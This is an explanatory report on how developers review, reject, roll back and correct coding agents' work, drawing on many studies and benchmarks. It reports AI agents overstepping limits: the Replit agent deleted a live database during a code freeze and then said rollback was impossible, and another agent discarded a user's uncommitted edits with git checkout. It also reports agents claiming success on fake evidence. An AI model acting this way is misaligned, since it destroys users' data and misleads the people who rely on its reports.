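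People aren't very good at judging tests by reading them. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals, on a series of short functions, each with an assertion written by an older OpenAI model. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error unless some condition holds. Participants recognized 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones. They were about equally confident in both kinds of judgment, and more experienced programmers did no better.

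One function returned the items that two lists share, without duplicates. The incorrect assertion kept duplicates from the first list, so it would have raised an error on a correct answer. Only 10% of the participants who saw it noticed the mistake.

All the incorrect assertions in the experiment were of this kind. A developer usually discovers such a mistake when the test fails on good code. A test that lets bad code pass is more dangerous, and there is less direct evidence on whether people notice such tests. Participants rated how completely each assertion described its function, but their ratings correlated only weakly with the number of bugs the assertion could catch (a rank correlation of 0.18).

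Participants who saw a comment describing the assertion were no more accurate than those who saw none, even when the comment was exactly right. Comments that left out part of the condition seem to have made participants less accurate and more confident. Accuracy was 54.3% with these comments and 62.7% with no comment, while confidence rose from 3.99 to 4.25 out of 5. The rise in confidence was statistically significant, but accuracy was significantly lower only when compared with exact comments, not with no comment.

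In a follow-up, ten more programmers thought aloud as they judged assertions. They often used a counterexample when they decided an assertion was wrong, but in 14 of those 18 cases they had already suspected a fault. Someone reviewing page links could look for a counterexample sooner by asking what a reader might do after clicking "3".

### What reviewers catch

In 2022, well before there were coding agents, Neil Perry and colleagues at Stanford found that people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. The assistant ran on an early code-writing model, so the study's figures don't apply to current agents.

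Researchers measure what reviewers catch by planting faults in code and counting how many the reviewers find. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 issues in 12 small programs and collected 72 reviews from 29 developers. The developers worked alone in a third of the reviews and started from a review by GPT-4 in another third. In the rest, they started from a review the researchers had prepared, which listed every planted issue and was presented as AI-generated.

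| | No AI review | GPT-4's review | Review listing every planted issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| All issues in the final review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines commented on, all reviewers combined | 484 | 371 | 407 |

GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average. If developers had also found half of the remaining 58%, as they did when working alone, they would have reached about 71% (0.42 + 0.58 × 0.5), but they reached only 50%. Part of the shortfall is probably because some issues are hard for both people and models. But developers also tended to stay on the lines that GPT-4 had commented on. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice and look less carefully yourself. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI review only after the person has submitted their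 own comments.

The AI reviews saved no time either, even when they listed every planted issue, because developers had to check each comment against the code. The extra issues that GPT-4 raised were mostly minor.

GPT-4 is an old model, but the third condition gives some idea of how people would use a much better one. People in that condition kept nearly all of the comments they were given, but every comment was correct, so the experiment can't show whether they would have rejected a convincing wrong one. The 50% is only a rough guide to how many bugs people catch in agent code, because most of the planted issues were maintenance problems, such as duplicated code, and no agent had written the programs.

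More recent experiments have mostly tested how people react to a label. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as AI-generated. The practitioners spent up to 60% longer looking at the labelled parts but scanned them no more thoroughly. Fourteen used the prompt shown in the label, either as background or as a requirement to check the code against. The code contained planted faults, but the researchers didn't record how many the practitioners found.

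In *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers reviewed four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. An AI label made no detectable difference to their ratings, but they rated the same code lower when the label named a junior author instead of a senior one. Some participants left no comments on code with bugs, so partway through the study the researchers began requiring at least one comment. The study can't show whether people catch more or fewer bugs in code they believe an AI wrote.

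*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed 116 people, and all but one said they had accepted AI code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. Only 25% said they thoroughly read every line before running it, and those who read more carefully reported such bugs less often (correlation −0.53). *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that open-source projects merged many agent-written security patches with familiar weaknesses, such as letting an attacker reach files outside the intended folder.

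Highlighting risky lines might direct a reviewer's attention, but there is little evidence that it does. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) tested highlights in a code review tool, and 48 of the 55 responses were negative. The tool highlighted test files and boilerplate, and it could also highlight lines that lowered the model's estimate of risk. People with complaints are more likely to respond, and the study didn't measure whether reviewers caught more faults.

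Explanations can also increase trust without improving accuracy. In an experiment with 34 people, *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) found that engineers trusted an AI reviewer more when it gave fuller explanations. It didn't test whether the engineers could tell when the reviewer was wrong. This is a serious gap because vague comments raised confidence in the assertion experiment.

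### AI reviewers

In the LeadDev survey, 47% of respondents said their organizations rely on AI agents to review the code those agents wrote. But 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it.

In the open-source projects covered by *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 71.08% of pull requests by agents had a recorded review, but 57.63% of those were reviewed only by agents. So about 30% of all pull requests by agents had a recorded review by a person. The share that people actually reviewed may be higher, because maintainers may read a change without leaving a comment.

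The best recent test of AI reviewers is a November 2026 experiment by Shen and colleagues. Three Claude models reviewed the same 90 agent-written patches to Django, a web framework. All the patches had passed the benchmark's tests, but the researchers classed 55 as wrong, using stricter tests and their own checks. The models could read the bug report and the project's code, run commands and write their own tests. Each model worked at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before answering.

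| | Wrong patches accepted: low effort | Medium | High | Correct patches rejected, high effort | Cost per review, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% | 2 of 35 | $0.12 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% | 3 of 35 | $0.05 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% | 4 of 35 | $0.01 |

The reviewers rarely rejected good patches, but even the best setting accepted nearly half the wrong ones. If one incoming patch in six is wrong, 83% are correct without review, compared with 91% of those that Opus accepts at high effort. That's a useful gain for twelve cents, but a team couldn't safely merge everything the reviewer accepts.

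The 45% probably overstates how many important faults the reviewers missed. An AI coder judged that for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the bug report didn't require the behavior the stricter test checked. It found a clear requirement for only six, and the reviewers accepted those least often. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that runs an AI review before every push, so the modest results run against their commercial interest.

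AI reviewers do better when general programming knowledge is enough to find the fault. In small tests in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude always caught textbook mistakes, including an off-by-one error in pagination. When the bug depended on specialist knowledge, detection ranged from 0% to 100%. In one case, all five reviews missed the planted bug, raised a different concern and declared the code correct. An AI reviewer would probably notice if page 3 started at item 40, but would probably miss a list that broke a rule found only in a client's contract. It might catch the back button fault from the diff, and would have a better chance if it could open the page in a browser.

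False alarms may be more common in everyday use than in Shen and colleagues' experiment. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) studied how developers responded to CodeRabbit. They accepted 36.2% of the functional defects it raised, and 35.8% of issues were false positives. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that asking a model to explain its verdict and propose a fix can make it reject more correct code. But the explanations are useful when the rejection is right. In a later replication, *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), a model judged that 99.5% of explanations for correct rejections identified the planted defect, and the proposed fix passed the tests in 93.1% of those reviews.

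### What a second reviewer adds

One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues gives two agents the same prompt and trusts the result more if they agree. Their agreement is weaker evidence if the agents tend to miss the same things.

Let *m* be the chance that a reviewer misses a faulty change. Let ρ be the correlation between two reviewers' misses, which is 0 if they miss faults independently and 1 if they always miss the same ones. The chance that both miss a fault is

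P(both miss) = *m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*)

One reviewer alone misses a share *m*, so the second reviewer catches an extra *m*(1 − *m*)(1 − ρ). This means that a correlation of 0.21 removes 21% of the second reviewer's benefit. If each reviewer misses half of 100 faulty changes, the results are:

| Correlation between misses | Faults that both miss | Extra faults the second reviewer catches |
|---|---|---|
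| 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.21 | 30 | 20 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 10 |
| 1 | 50 | 0 |

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges, so the ten provide about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The correlation may be different for code reviewers. It is probably higher for two models from the same company, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that such models share more of their errors. More accurate models also share more errors, so using better models may not make a second opinion more independent.

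Running the same model a second time may not change the verdict, but it could give a developer new problems to look into. When Shen and colleagues repeated 20 of the Opus reviews, none of the verdicts changed. However, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports that only 52.2% of the findings from two reviews by the same model appeared in both.

An agent reviewing its own code is also usually looking for faults it has already missed, because it tried to fix the ones it noticed before reporting that it was finished. If it didn't think of the back button while writing the code, it may not think of it during the review.

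A second reviewer also adds false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 6% of good changes and either can block a merge, together they will block between 6% and 12% of the good ones, depending on how often they reject the same changes.

A person and a model may review code better together than two models would. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT raised only 10% of the points that human reviewers had made about the same pull requests, and about 40% of the additional points it raised were meaningful. Some of this difference reflects what people and models choose to comment on, so it doesn't prove that they miss problems independently of each other. The benefit also depends on the person looking at the code before reading the model's comments, because otherwise they may miss the same problems the model did.

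### Deciding what a person should read

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents should replace human reviewers. A person reads the diff, while an agent can read the full files, the tests, the history of every changed function and the documentation, then fix the problem and rerun the tests. These are real advantages, and people found only half the planted issues. But the reviewers in the Django experiment could read the code and run tests, and they still accepted many wrong patches. Nobody in these studies gave the same faulty agent code to people and to current models, so it's unclear which would catch more faults.

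A team can make this choice separately for each change. Meta's system filters changes by who or what wrote them, applies fixed rules and a risk score, and has a model review the code. Changes that pass these steps and a final set of automatic checks can merge without waiting for a human reviewer. CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that most of the company's own low-risk changes ship without human review. He would have an engineer who owns the relevant area review changes to payments, access rules, database structures or shared APIs.

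Osmani suggests deciding how closely to review code by how much damage a fault could do, how long the code will be in use, and how many people need to understand it. By that standard, the risk of a broken back button on an internal list might not justify reading the diff, and two minutes of clicking through the page would probably reveal the fault. If the same pull request changes an API that other teams' applications use, someone who knows those applications should read that part line by line.

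## Rejecting, undoing and taking over

A developer who finds that the back button returns readers to page 1 has to decide what to do with the agent's work. The numbered pages are otherwise fine, so throwing them all away would be wasteful. If the agent had built infinite scroll instead, there might be little worth keeping.

| Response | Works best when | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Reject part of the diff | The fault sits in a piece that nothing else needs | The remaining pieces may depend on it after all |
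| Ask again | The approach is sound and the fault is easy to describe | The failed attempt stays in the prompt |
| Return to a checkpoint | The last turn went wrong and the work before it was good | Some of the agent's changes may survive |
| Start afresh | Several corrections have failed, or the request itself was poor | The agent has to explore the project again |
| Finish by hand | The developer knows the fix and it is small | It takes the developer's time, and the agent may not notice the edit |

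The back button fault is a good case for asking the agent again, because the user can describe it in one sentence. Anthropic advises users to name only what is wrong, instead of rephrasing the whole request, so that the agent leaves the rest of the work unchanged.

Partial rejection works well for changes that nobody requested. If the agent also upgraded an unrelated date library, the developer can reject that change and accept the rest. But if the developer rejects the change to the API and keeps the list component, the component will need a total count that the API doesn't send. After a partial rejection, the developer should run the tests again, because the agent tested only the complete change. The agent also needs to know what was rejected, because its prompt may still list that edit as done.

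Developers mostly ask the agent to revise its work rather than reject or undo it. Kumar and colleagues watched 19 developers work on 33 issues with the Cursor agent in early 2025. When the agent changed code, participants rejected the changes only 10% of the time, and they returned to a checkpoint in 15% of the issues. Of their prompts for code changes, 52% were requests to refine something the agent had already written. Most participants were new to Cursor, so experienced users might return to checkpoints more often. One participant warned that repeatedly asking the agent to fix a mistake could lead it further down the wrong path, and thought it better to revert or explain the task in more detail.

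### Whether a fresh start helps

Anthropic recommends starting a new session after two failed attempts to correct the same problem. By then the session is full of failed approaches, and the company says that a clean one with a better prompt "almost always" does better, though it gives no measurements. *The Debugging Decay Index* (2025) offers some support from older models. Their success at repairing code fell with each further attempt, and well-timed fresh starts improved the results of all six models tested. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, went from 72.56% to 82.82%.

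In the largest test of restarts, however, letting the first run continue usually worked better. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 147,002 recorded runs of coding agents to work out what would have happened if a monitor had stopped unpromising runs early and started new ones. Each task had a fixed budget of tokens (the units of text that a model processes), so a restart left fewer tokens for the new run. In 216 of the 224 combinations of budget and stopping rule, continuing solved more tasks at a lower average cost.

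These restarts used the same instructions and threw away everything the agent had found. A developer who starts again usually knows what went wrong and can explain it in the new prompt, so the result is weak evidence against Anthropic's advice. It is better evidence against retrying with the same prompt. Keeping good edits also seems to matter. Srinivasan and colleagues describe an earlier system that solved 66.6% of tasks without restarts, 66.8% when it restarted from nothing and 71.8% when it restarted with saved edits. A developer can do something similar by clearing the conversation but keeping the code that works.

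### What checkpoints and version control restore

According to Anthropic, Claude Code keeps file copies for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session, and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one. The developer picks an earlier message from a menu and chooses what to restore:

- **Code and conversation.** The files go back, and the failed attempt leaves the prompt. This suits a misread request, and the original message returns to the input box for editing.
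- **Code only.** The files go back, but the model can still read what it tried. This helps if the attempt uncovered something useful, such as a limit in the API.
- **Conversation only.** The files stay as they are. This suits a long discussion that led nowhere, though the model may lose its record of edits that are still in the project.

Anthropic says that a rewind leaves in place changes made by shell commands, most subagents' edits, and usually the developer's own edits outside Claude Code. A developer who rewinds after the agent has installed a package and run a script may therefore have the old list component alongside files from the new version.

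Version control fills many of these gaps. Git, the most common system, records every committed change, whether an editing tool, a script or a person made it. It can restore one file or the whole project, or add a new commit that cancels an old one and keeps the work done since. But it can't restore work that nobody committed, and in most projects developers set it to ignore some files, such as local settings. Committing before a large task gives the developer a reliable point to return to.

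Neither method reaches beyond the files:

- **Databases.** If the agent deletes a column of customer addresses, restoring the code that deleted it doesn't bring back the addresses. That takes a database backup, and a backup from last night lacks this morning's orders.
- **Deployments.** A team can put the old version of a site back online. Any customers the faulty version charged twice still need refunds.
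- **Sent messages.** Once an agent has emailed 5,000 customers, the company can only send a correction.

The session logs fit this pattern. Tang and colleagues found 11 episodes with damage that was hard to reverse. Five of these affected external systems, and only one was confined to the code or the task. Among the 1,361 episodes with easily reversed damage, about 3% affected external systems.

### The deleted Replit database

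The best-known case of lost production data happened on Replit, a platform for building software with an agent. The AI Incident Database dates it to July 18, 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing the agent when it deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing in production may change, and told the agent not to proceed without human approval.

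The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. That was wrong, or at least far too pessimistic, because Lemkin got the data back. The Stack quotes Replit's description of its rollback feature, which covers edits, database changes and the conversation with the AI. The agent's statements about what can be recovered, like its explanation that it had "panicked", are only generated text, so a developer in the same position should stop the agent and check the platform's backups and documentation before giving up on the data.

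Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began automatically separating development and production databases, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode for planning without changing the code. The separation is the most important change because the freeze was only an instruction, and the agent could still reach the live data.

### When to finish by hand

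Suppose each correction costs *c* minutes of the developer's time, including the time to check the result, and succeeds with probability *s*. The developer always pays for the first correction and, with probability 1 − *s*, ends up back at the start. The expected cost *E* of correcting until it works is therefore

*E* = *c* + (1 − *s*)*E*, which gives *E* = *c*/*s*

The developer should take over when *c*/*s* exceeds the time to do the job by hand. If a correction costs 6 minutes and the manual fix takes 20:

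| Chance that a correction works | Expected cost of correcting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 ÷ 0.5 = 12 minutes | Ask again |
| 0.2 | 6 ÷ 0.2 = 30 minutes | Take over |

The break-even chance is 6/20, or 0.3.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, so that a fifth correction has the same chance as the first. That is rarely true, because a failure is evidence that the task is hard for this agent. If ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two attempts at the same task, the chance of success after one failure is

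*s*(1 − ρ)

Srinivasan and colleagues measured correlations of 0.71 to 0.82 between repeated runs on the same task. At those values, a 0.5 chance of success falls to between 0.09 and 0.14 after one failure, well below the break-even point. The developer in the example should therefore try one correction and take over if it fails. This takes an average of 6 + 0.5 × 20 = 16 minutes, compared with 20 for taking over immediately.

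Those correlations come from separate runs with identical instructions, so they probably exaggerate the problem for corrections. A message that contains something new, such as the file the agent overlooked, can raise the chance of success, but repeating the same complaint probably won't. *Failure as a Process* (2026) found that once an agent had settled on a wrong diagnosis, further repair attempts were unlikely to help. In 82% of failed recoveries, the agent kept working without making progress. So after a failure, it makes sense to take over unless the next message would add something new.

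The time and effort required are also hard to estimate. A developer who does other work while the agent runs spends time only on writing the message and checking the result. The developer still has to check, because agents claimed success on fake evidence in 26% of the failed runs in the same study. A manual fix may take longer than expected if the developer first has to understand 300 lines of the agent's code.

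Taking over often means editing a few lines. Participants in the study by Kumar and colleagues wrote some code themselves in 14 issues, and in 10 of those they only edited the agent's suggestions. They solved 11 of the 14 (79%), compared with 5 of the 15 issues (33%) in which they wrote none. Writing code may not have caused the success, since people may be more willing to make small edits when a solution is already close. The researchers had asked participants to use the agent for everything except small changes, so the study provides little evidence about full takeovers.

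In the logs Tang and colleagues studied, developers took over most often when the agent had done more than they asked. They did so in 13.33% of the resolved episodes of that kind. The researchers suggest this is because clicking "undo" is easier than describing a rollback.

### Why maintainers refuse agents' pull requests

In a shared project, the person who decides whether to accept an agent's work is often a maintainer, someone responsible for the project who may never have spoken to the agent. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that five agents submitted to public projects on GitHub. Maintainers merged 71.48% of them. The rate was 84% for documentation, 64% for bug fixes and 55% for performance improvements. Unmerged pull requests tended to be larger, and each additional failed automatic check was associated with about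 15% lower odds of a merge.

It also varied by agent, from 43% for GitHub Copilot to 83% for OpenAI Codex. These figures are a poor way to rank the agents' skill, because people use the agents differently. Some may review the work before they open a pull request, while others may open one as soon as the agent starts.

The researchers then read a sample of 600 rejected pull requests, of which 562 were still accessible:

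| Main reason | Pull requests | Share of 562 |
|---|---|---|
| No meaningful human review | 228 | 41% |
| Duplicate of other work | 142 | 25% |
| Failed builds or tests | 99 | 18% |
| Wrong or incomplete code | 34 | 6% |
| Unwanted feature | 24 | 4% |
| Other, such as the wrong branch or a licensing problem | 35 | 6% |

Bad code explains only about a quarter of these, even counting failed builds. But nobody knows how good the 228 unreviewed changes were. Some duplicates may also come from developers who gave the same task to several agents and kept the best result.

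*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) looked only at pull requests with human comments in more popular projects. Of 353 rejections, 35.7% resulted from clear failures by the agent, 31.2% resulted from the project's workflow, such as inactivity or a newer change that replaced the old one, and 33.1% had no visible reason. The agent's work was therefore at fault in between 36% and 69% of the rejections, depending on how many of the unexplained ones it caused.

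Studies of bug fixes alone find a similar mixture. In *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026) spent about 100 person-hours grouping 326 unmerged fixes under 12 reasons. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 306 and found that the most common problem was that the fix had become less relevant over time. According to *VeeReview* (2026), inactivity was the most common reason in that study, at 17.3%, and failed automatic checks accounted for 6.9%. All these studies draw on the same collection of pull requests, so they don't independently confirm one another.

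Among rejected pull requests with review comments, however, the main problem was code that didn't work, according to a study cited in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026). For a developer about to submit an agent's work, the easiest precautions are to search for existing work on the same problem, run the project's checks and keep the change small.

Maintainers sometimes take over an agent's work instead of rejecting it. In 28 of the 364 merged pull requests that Peralta and colleagues inspected, a reviewer added commits before the merge, usually to add missing tests, fix the setup of the automatic checks or follow the project's conventions. In another 28, the agent revised its work after feedback.

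### How agents handle a person's edits

A developer who fixes one part by hand often wants the agent to do the rest. *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) found changes attributed to the user in 59.0% of SWE-chat sessions. It also introduces a test of how agents handle changes someone makes to the code during a task.

The main test uses 200 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified. While the agent works on a bug, a simulated user edits the relevant code in a plausible way that conflicts with the correct repair. These edits average seven lines. In the pagination task, such an edit might count pages from 0, so that clicking "3" shows items 61 to 80. The researchers checked that, with the edit in place, the known correct repair failed its tests or no longer applied cleanly. The harness inserts the edit when the agent reaches that code, up to three times, with a message from the user defending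 it.

| Tasks solved, average of three runs | Working alone | With conflicting edits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 80.5% | 79.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2% | 83.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 72.7% | 68.3% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 75.2% | 70.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 70.3% | 64.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.7% | 66.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.8% | 63.8% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 57.2% | 40.7% |

The average loss was 7.7 percentage points. How well a model worked alone didn't predict its loss well. MiniMax M2.7 ranked third alone and eighth with the edits. The two strongest models lost little here, but on 25 longer tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark, Opus 4.8 lost 10 points and GPT 5.5 lost 8. That sample is small, with two runs per task.

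Interruption alone doesn't seem to lower scores. When the user's edit was a correct step toward the repair, the average score across seven models changed by only 0.1 points. In a single-run comparison of four models, messages without an edit had little consistent effect, while edits without a message lowered every score by 1.0 to 9.5 points.

Tan and colleagues examined 526 runs in which the user edited the code and the agent failed a task the same model had solved alone. In 63.3%, the agent left the user's conflicting code in place. In another 13.9% it replaced that code with something else that was wrong, and in 11.6% it corrected only part of what the edit had affected. They conclude that agents need to get better at noticing that the code has changed, reconciling the change with the task, and testing the behavior it affects. Among the agents that opposed the edit, those that succeeded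 typically ran no more tests afterward than those that failed, with a median of one in both groups.

The benchmark counts it as a failure when an agent obeys a user who insists on a bad edit. A real developer who insists on counting pages from 0 may have a reason, and an agent that quietly overrules them could do more harm than one that complies. The best response would often be to point out the conflict and ask, but the scores depend only on whether the final code passes the tests. The silent edits don't raise this problem, and they still lowered MiniMax M2.7's score by 9.5 points.

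### Handing the work back

These failures suggest that before an agent continues from hand-edited code, the developer should tell it what changed, why, which parts must stay, and what to test. The developer should also say whether the edit is a decision or only an attempt, because otherwise the agent has to guess whether to keep it or fix it.

Suppose the developer has fixed the back button by hand and wants the agent to finish the filters. The message could be:

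> I edited the list component so that the page number comes from the address, as in `?page=3`. Reread that file before you change anything. Keep the page number in the address, but you can improve the rest of my edit. Now make the list return to page 1 when someone changes a filter. If that conflicts with my edit, tell me before you work around it. Then use a browser to test the filter and going back from an item on page 3.

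Nobody has tested messages like this one. In SWE-Touch, announcing an edit didn't consistently help, but the simulated user always claimed that a wrong edit was correct and never said what to check.

The developer should also commit the edit before handing over. Opus 4.8 typically removed the simulated user's changes with `git checkout`, which discards uncommitted work, or `git stash`, which sets it aside. That was useful in the test because the edits were wrong, but `git checkout` could also erase hours of good work.

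It's safest to edit the code while the agent is stopped. One participant in the study by Kumar and colleagues worked on the code at the same time as the agent, which duplicated part of the fix, so the participant had to reject the agent's changes.

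## Whether agents take correction and keep to it

A developer who asks an agent to replace infinite scroll with numbered pages wants it to change the current list and remember the preference when it builds the next one. Agents can fail at either. Researchers can rarely tell from session logs whether a correction worked, so they mostly test this with benchmarks in which a language model plays the developer.

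### Giving the agent its task in pieces

These benchmarks usually start from coding tasks that have a complete description and a way to check the finished code. A session then goes roughly like this:

1. The agent receives a short request that leaves out much of the description.
2. The simulated user, which has the rest, reads the agent's reply and sometimes its code.
3. The simulated user answers a question, adds a requirement or objects to something, and the agent continues.
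4. When the session ends, the benchmark checks the code.

Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) measure this loss most clearly in *SWE-INTERACT*, because they ran the same 75 tasks both ways with the same final checks. Their simulated user, modeled on the "expert nitpicker" from SWE-chat, writes tersely, searches the agent's files and reveals requirements one at a time.

| Tasks solved | Full description at the start | Requirements revealed in conversation |
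|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT 5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.7% |

The two strongest models solved about half as many tasks in conversation, and took three to four times as many steps. Most of the loss came from having to get the details through conversation at all, and only a small part came from the user's nitpicking. Opus 4.8 solved 29.3% of tasks when a more forthcoming user gave the requirements on request, compared with 22.7% with the nitpicking user running on the same model.

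A model then labelled the causes of failure in 287 unsuccessful runs. Technical bugs and forgotten requirements each made up about a third of the labels. A forgotten requirement is one that the user stated in an earlier turn and the agent never implemented. Another 12% of labels were for failures where the simulator never passed on something the agent needed.

*Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) measured how much a user's replies help a coding agent. It turned 500 bug reports into brief opening requests and gave a simulated user the full report but no access to the code. On a sample of 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini solved 68% when the user replied and 40% when the user stopped after the first message. Three other models lost 10 to 14 percentage points without the replies. The agent also has to ask for the details it lacks. On the full set, GPT-5-mini solved 34.3% with a standard harness,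 which rarely led it to seek information, and 58.8% when it was instructed to keep a list of unknown details and ask about them.

### What corrections achieve

*UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) ran tests after every turn, so its results show how quickly an agent gets to working code. It gave 11 agents 72 bug-fixing tasks, with up to five turns for a single bug and eight for two linked ones. A simulated user writes the messages, drawing on a fixed pool of facts for each task. Some messages are vague, and some are wrong about the bug's cause, in proportions based on real sessions with a commercial coding assistant.

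| Tasks solved within | 1 turn | 2 turns | 4 turns | 8 turns | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.0% | 56.9% | 76.4% | 80.6% | 0.640 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.9% | 47.2% | 66.7% | 76.4% | 0.593 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18.1% | 43.1% | 66.7% | 80.6% | 0.569 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12.5% | 38.9% | 70.8% | 81.9% | 0.561 |
| Kimi K3 (lowest of the 11) | 18.1% | 27.8% | 44.4% | 56.9% | 0.391 |

The score rewards speed. A solved task earns

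(*K* + 1 − *k*)/*K*

where *K* is the number of turns allowed and *k* the number used, with a turn that changes no code counting as half. An unsolved task earns 0. With five turns allowed, a task solved on the second earns 0.8.

GPT-6 Astra did worst of these five after one turn and best after eight, so a single-turn test would have been misleading about it. But some of the rise from the first column to the last comes from the user later supplying facts held back at the start, not from correction, and in 22 of the 72 tasks the second bug only comes up later. On a separate set of 42 fully described tasks, Fable 5.1 solved 78.6% and GPT-6 Astra 61.9%. Because the two sets contain different tasks, the gap between their scores isn't a measured drop like the one in SWE-INTERACT.

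Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) counted how many corrections each agent needed in *SWE-Together*. They rebuilt 109 tasks from recorded sessions, with a simulated user who sent the original user's later requests when the situation called for them. A model judged the finished code against a fixed list of goals. An explicit correction counted as 1 and a gentler hint as 0.2. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 63% of tasks with an average count of 1.38, and MiniMax 2.7 solved 40% with 2.17. Across seven models, the correlation between success and corrections was −0.92, meaning that models that solved more tasks generally needed fewer corrections.

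Better agents therefore needed less correcting, but the best one still needed more than one correction per task. Ordinary tasks probably need fewer corrections, since the researchers kept only sessions in which the user had written several messages. The 63% is also a better result than it seems, because the code from the original sessions passed only about 78% of the time by the same standard.

Agents seem to handle new requests much better than reports that their code failed. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), agents implemented the newly requested behavior on the first response 77.3% of the time. But when the code for a stage failed its checks and the agent received a report of the failure, the stage became fully correct within two revisions only 15.4% of the time. This is a strict standard, since everything the user has asked for so far must work, and the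 stages that fail on the first attempt are also likely to be harder.

In 20.9% of the cases where an agent fixed one requirement, another stated requirement was still unmet. For example, an agent might restore the page links but lose the code that returns to page 1 when a reader changes a filter. A developer who checks only the requirement they complained about would miss the other problem.

### Whether simulated users behave like real ones

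All these results depend on a model playing the developer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with 451 people playing the same role on a customer-service benchmark. The same agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The simulated customers volunteered more details, stayed polite and rarely pushed back. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's messages.

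An agent's success rate also depends on which model plays the user. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that the rate varied by up to 9 percentage points. In SWE-INTERACT, Opus 4.8 solved 22.7% of tasks with one model as the user and 30.7% with another.

Designers of coding benchmarks have responded by basing their simulators on records of real developers. For SWE-Together, four people tried to pick the real session from pairs of one real and one simulated session. They chose the simulated one 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

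But a simulated user can write convincing messages and still react to the wrong things. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) tested for this by identifying which of the agent's actions the real user had objected to in each of 89 recorded sessions. They then instructed one agent to repeat those actions and another to avoid them. If the simulated user reacts as the real one did, the agent that avoids those actions should do better work with fewer messages from the user.

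With SWE-Together's simulator, the avoiding agent won 55.6% of comparisons, and with SWE-INTERACT's it won 50.6%. Neither result differs significantly from chance. When the agent did something new, SWE-Together's simulator often had no suitable message, and in 96.1% of its replays it at some point just accepted the work or told the agent to carry on. Kim and colleagues built a simulator that tracks what the user wanted and why, and with it the avoiding agent won 66.3% of comparisons. But in 52.2% of replays, their simulator still asked for extra work that the real user never requested. The researchers were comparing their own design with rivals, one of which they had to adapt to these tasks.

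Zhou and colleagues would keep using simulators, which are fast and repeatable. They suggest comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks. They also caution that their customer-service findings may not extend to coding. The choice of simulator could easily produce a gap of three or four points between two agents, but the halving of scores in SWE-INTERACT is probably too large for that to be the only cause.

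### Why corrections fail

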